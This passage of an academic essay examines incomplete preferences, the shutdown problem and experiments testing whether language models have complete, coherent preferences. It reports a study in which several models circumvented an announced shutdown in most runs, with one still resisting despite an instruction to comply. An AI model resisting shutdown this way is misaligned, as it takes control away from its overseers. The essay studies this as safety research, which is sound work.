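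Thornley thinks designers might fail to train an aversion to resisting shutdown that holds in every circumstance, and he intends the preference gaps as a safeguard in case they do. Thorstad answers that an imperfectly trained agent is still very different from one that would cause a catastrophe after people had begged it to stop. He is right that the theorem doesn't show that such agents are likely. But they are possible and the safeguard is easy to add, which is reason enough for a designer to include it.

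Experiments on language models give some support to both sides. Thorstad discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved maths problems and learned partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 (all 2025), got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by adding an explanation of how to comply to the instruction.

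Completeness also raises a problem for agents that treat human requests as evidence. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences while learning them from her choices. It can act, do nothing, or defer to her, and if it defers she may switch it off. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that the robot will always stay under her supervision if she is rational. If she makes mistakes, it will stay under her supervision only if it takes account of its uncertainty about what she wants.

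Suppose the person is the woman with the egg and the album, and the robot makes her choose between them every day. She picks the egg on some days and the album on others. If the robot assumes that her preferences are complete, it will treat some of these choices as errors, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot must allow for gaps in her preferences, which it can do by modelling her with several competing utility functions instead of one. They make the same criticism of a common way of training language models, in which people compare two answers and must pick one even if they find the two incomparable.

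Benavoli and colleagues would give up continuity instead of completeness for the robot's own attitude to shutdown. If obeying a shutdown request is worth 100 points, a task worth 150 will outweigh it. They therefore rank options first by whether the robot obeys, and consider the task only to break ties, so no task is important enough to justify disobedience. But when outcomes are uncertain, applying this ranking strictly would make the robot abandon any task, however valuable, for a very slightly higher chance of obeying.

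## Language models asked to choose: do more capable systems have complete preferences?

The coherence argument predicts that sufficiently capable agents will look like expected utility maximisers. Researchers can test this on language models, because they can ask a model the same question thousands of times and compare weak models with strong ones. Developers also don't usually try to create preference gaps in these models, as Cullen's team did, or to fill them.

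### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They sampled about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs and asked about each sampled pair 20 times, ten in each order.

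They then fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Their statistical model assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one answer to the next, around a mean μ and with a spread σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Equal means give a probability of 50 per cent, and the probability rises towards 100 per cent as x pulls ahead.

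They tested four properties and compared the results with each model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Property | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | how lopsided the choices are on an average pair | rises with capability |
| **Transitivity** | how often three outcomes form a cycle | under 1% in the largest models |
| **Fit to a utility function** | share of new pairs on which the fitted utilities predict the usual choice | rises with capability (correlation 0.76) |
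| **Expected utility** | gap between a lottery's utility and the average utility of its prizes | shrinks with capability (correlation −0.87) |

In the conference version, Mazeika and colleagues compared GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, with a program that answers at random. GPT-4o chose the same outcome in 90.3 per cent of its answers on an average pair, and its fitted utilities predicted 92.0 per cent of new pairs. The random program scored 58.7 and 50.3 per cent. (Its first score is above 50 because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten and ten.)

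So the choices are far from random, and one utility function summarises most of them. Stronger models are also more consistent, which fits the prediction about capable agents but doesn't support the reasoning behind it. The models faced no sequence of offers in which a gap in their preferences could have left them worse off, so their greater consistency need not come from pressure to avoid dominated strategies.

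### Decisive or complete?

The completeness score measures how decisively an agent chooses. An agent that is indifferent between all 500 outcomes has complete preferences, but it would score 58.7 per cent if it answered at random. An agent with a preferential gap between every pair of outcomes could get the same score, although its preferences are incomplete.

A high score does limit how many gaps there can be. GPT-4o would average 90.3 per cent if it chose at random on about 23 per cent of pairs and always the same way on the rest. But this share depends on the list of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues included an asteroid devastating the Earth and a gift of $10, and almost any agent would consistently choose the $10 over the asteroid. A list of eggs, albums and other things of roughly similar appeal could give a very different figure.

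A good fit doesn't rule out gaps either, because the fitted model lets the utilities of some outcomes vary more than those of others. Suppose the utility of the egg stays close to 0 and that of the egg with a dollar stays close to 0.1, while the album's varies widely around 0.05. The model then predicts that an agent will almost always choose the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, but will choose the album over either of them about half the time. A woman with a preferential gap between the album and the egg might choose the same way.

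An agent that is forced to choose can't report that it has no preference. Like the robot that Benavoli and colleagues describe, a researcher may then mistake a gap in the agent's preferences for error. If a language model sometimes picks one of two options and sometimes the other, its choices between those two alone can't show whether it is indifferent, has a gap, or has a slight preference that noise often hides.

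Some models give the same letter even when the options are swapped. GPT-4o, for example, answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as expressing indifference. They point out that utility functions fit much better when answers are averaged over both orders, which turns a constant "A" into an even split. When they raised the money to $10,000, GPT-4o took the money in both orders, and when they cut it to $1,000, it took the car.

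This is good evidence that the constant "A" doesn't reflect a firm preference. But an even split is as consistent with a preferential gap as with indifference. The $7,000 bonus doesn't distinguish them either, because it is large, and the woman with the egg would also give up the album for enough money. To find out whether GPT-4o was indifferent, the researchers would have had to offer it something like $3,050.

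### Replications and a ladder of improvements

Later studies have confirmed the basic finding. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models in four areas, including religion and public policy. The fitted utilities predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of new choices, averaging 94.4 per cent. However, the preferences did not become incentives that changed the models' behaviour.

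A model asked which state of the world it prefers doesn't have to act on its answer, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, a model picked one of two questions and answered it, and in another it picked one of two work assignments and began work. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. But Wang and colleagues calculated preference strength by fitting a score to each option, a method that assumes completeness and so can't detect incomplete preferences.

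Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, came closer to testing for gaps in models' preferences. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best, for example by making a recession milder at every step. They asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair. If a model prefers each version to the one before it, a better version should win at least as often as a worse one against the same statement.

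When models saw two versions side by side, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time on average. When they compared versions with the fixed statements instead, only 59.5 per cent of the seven-step sequences never fell. The table gives this percentage for some of the models, with and without reasoning before the answer.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 25.3 | 58.2 |
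| **GPT-5.4 Mini** | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| **GPT-5.4** | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| **GLM-4.5** | 79.5 | 70.7 |

GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both columns, so Ajavi and colleagues reject the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped every OpenAI model but not GLM-4.5.

Their test is very strict because one small dip makes a whole sequence fail. It would also misclassify some agents with gaps in their preferences. An agent that chose by tossing a fair coin against all seven versions would almost always fail, because seven sets of 20 tosses rarely come out in rising order. But this probably explains few of the failures. The researchers report that models usually chose one side nearly every time and then reversed at a neighbouring step, which looks more like inconsistency than a lack of preference.

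The average results for Opus 4.6 hardly changed from the worst version to the best. A gap in the model's preferences could explain this, because improving one option would make no difference. But so could a mixture of firm preferences, if some outcomes beat all seven versions of a given statement and others lost to all seven. We can't tell which explanation is right from an average over 100 outcomes.

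### Several rankings in one model

If a model's choices come from one ranking plus noise, and the noise is the same for every option, its choice frequencies must satisfy a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. For example, if it picks X over Y 70 per cent of the time and Y over Z 80 per cent of the time, it must pick X over Z at least 80 per cent of the time.

An agent that chooses at random when it has a preferential gap between two options breaks this rule. It always takes the egg with a dollar over the plain egg, and takes the plain egg over the album half the time. The rule therefore requires it to always take the egg with a dollar over the album, but it does so only half the time.

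*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested the rule on seven models whose weights are public. It used four sets of 50 items: jokes, people a runaway car might hit, the populations of American cities, and the half-lives of isotopes. The models broke the rule more often than a single ranking with uniform noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed fixed. For instance, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

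They then assumed that a model draws one of several rankings at random for each answer. This often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did, especially for the car dilemmas and the half-lives. On the car dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings a model effectively used ranged from 1.0 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human answers. Estimates near five are less reliable, because the method worked well on artificial data only up to four rankings.

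A collection of rankings resembles the sets of utility functions that represent incomplete preferences. If all the rankings put the egg with a dollar above the plain egg but they disagree about the album, choices drawn from them have the pattern of a preference gap. But several rankings also appeared where there is a right answer. DeepSeek-R1 placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to confusion about particular cities, and similar confusion could explain some of the moral choices. One ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices in the car dilemmas, but its choices among jokes required about three, so a model can have a single ranking in one area and several in another.

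These results don't contradict the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*. A model's preferences can violate strong stochastic transitivity without containing any cycles, and the 50 items in each set were much more similar to each other than an asteroid is to a kayak.

### Testing the four axioms

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) used questionnaires to test completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence directly. Some questions gave the model a clear goal, while others left it to form its own preference. Across several model families and sizes, models that reasoned before answering made a consistently higher share of decisions that satisfied the axioms than models that did not. Tak and colleagues conclude that models without reasoning often fail even basic requirements of rationality.

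The headline score combines the four axioms, so a higher score does not necessarily mean fewer gaps in a model's preferences. The most detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, choosing between a sure sum and a gamble. With reasoning enabled, it switched sharply to the gamble once the gamble's average payout exceeded the sure sum. Reasoning makes these options easy to rank because the model can calculate their average payouts, but it could not rank an egg against an album this way.

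Even with money, Qwen3-4B departed from the expected value model when the odds were unknown. It strongly favoured a known 50 per cent chance of a prize over an unknown chance of the same prize, much like Jaffray's bettor with the urn. It was also easy to sway, and never gambled when Tak and colleagues told it to feel even mildly afraid.

### Filling in someone else's preferences

A language model may also have to work out what someone prefers from an incomplete description. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested this in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*. They gave other agents' rankings to GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b, then asked questions that the rankings did not always answer. The experiment measures how well models reason about stated preferences, so it provides no evidence about whether their own preferences are complete.

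Suppose a customer ranks a coat above a bag, the bag above a hat, and the hat above gloves. Her ranking doesn't settle whether she would rather have the coat and gloves or the bag and hat, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. On questions of this kind, all four models almost always picked the bundle with the best single item. They did so even when that bundle contained only one item and the alternative contained 20, and they rarely mentioned that they were making an assumption.

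The models made different errors when given a list of comparisons and asked whether one item ranked above another. The answer can be determined only if a chain of comparisons connects the two items. Claude and Gemini tended to give a definite answer when there was no such chain. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b tended to stop searching too soon and call a pair incomparable when a chain existed.

Adding "not enough information" to the possible answers helped on some tasks. On the chain questions, it made Gemini better at spotting undetermined pairs, but it led Claude to choose that answer even when the comparisons determined which option ranked higher. So researchers can't solve forced choice just by adding a "no preference" option. A model might choose it too often or too rarely, and it would have good reason to choose it both when it is indifferent and when its preferences don't rank the options.

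When the answer here is undetermined, the customer may have a gap in her preferences, or she may know which bundle she wants and not have said. An assistant that silently fills in missing comparisons would treat her the same way in either case.

### A small bonus for a language model

The small-improvement argument suggests a better experiment. GPT-4o's choice between $3,000 and a car would be a natural starting point:

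1. Find a pair that the model splits evenly, averaging over both orders and several wordings.
2. Check that the model reliably prefers a slightly better version of each option, such as $3,050 to $3,000, and the car with a full tank to the same car with an empty one.
3. Offer $3,050 against the original car, and $3,000 against the car with a full tank.
4. See whether the even split survives.

As with the egg and the album, both splits should stay close to 50/50 if the model has a gap in its preferences, but not if it is indifferent. A model that always answers "A", whichever order the options are in, would also produce an even split, so the experimenter should check whether the bonus changes that pattern.

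Noise could also keep the splits near even, which is why step 2 matters. If the noise were the same for every option, a bonus too small to shift the choice between money and car would also be too small to make the model reliably choose $3,050 over $3,000. Extra noise about cars alone could explain an even split between money and car, but then the model shouldn't reliably prefer the car with the full tank, unless the same noise affects both cars at once.

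That last possibility would be a complete ranking that changes between answers. It is harder to check whether choices made close together are consistent with a language model than with the woman, because within one conversation the model's earlier answers are part of its input, and that alone might keep its later answers consistent with them.

The experiment also needs many more answers per pair than usual. With 20 answers, the standard error of an even split is 11 percentage points, so a real shift from 50 to 60 per cent could easily go unnoticed. Collecting 400 answers would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points.

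No study appears to have run the whole test on ordinary language models. Mazeika and colleagues changed only one side of a single evenly split pair, and they changed it by thousands of dollars. Ajavi and colleagues improved outcomes in smaller steps and on a large scale, but they did so to look for falls in the win rate. They did not single out evenly split pairs or go on to improve the statements they had held fixed. To run the whole test, their method would need only those two additions and more answers per pair.
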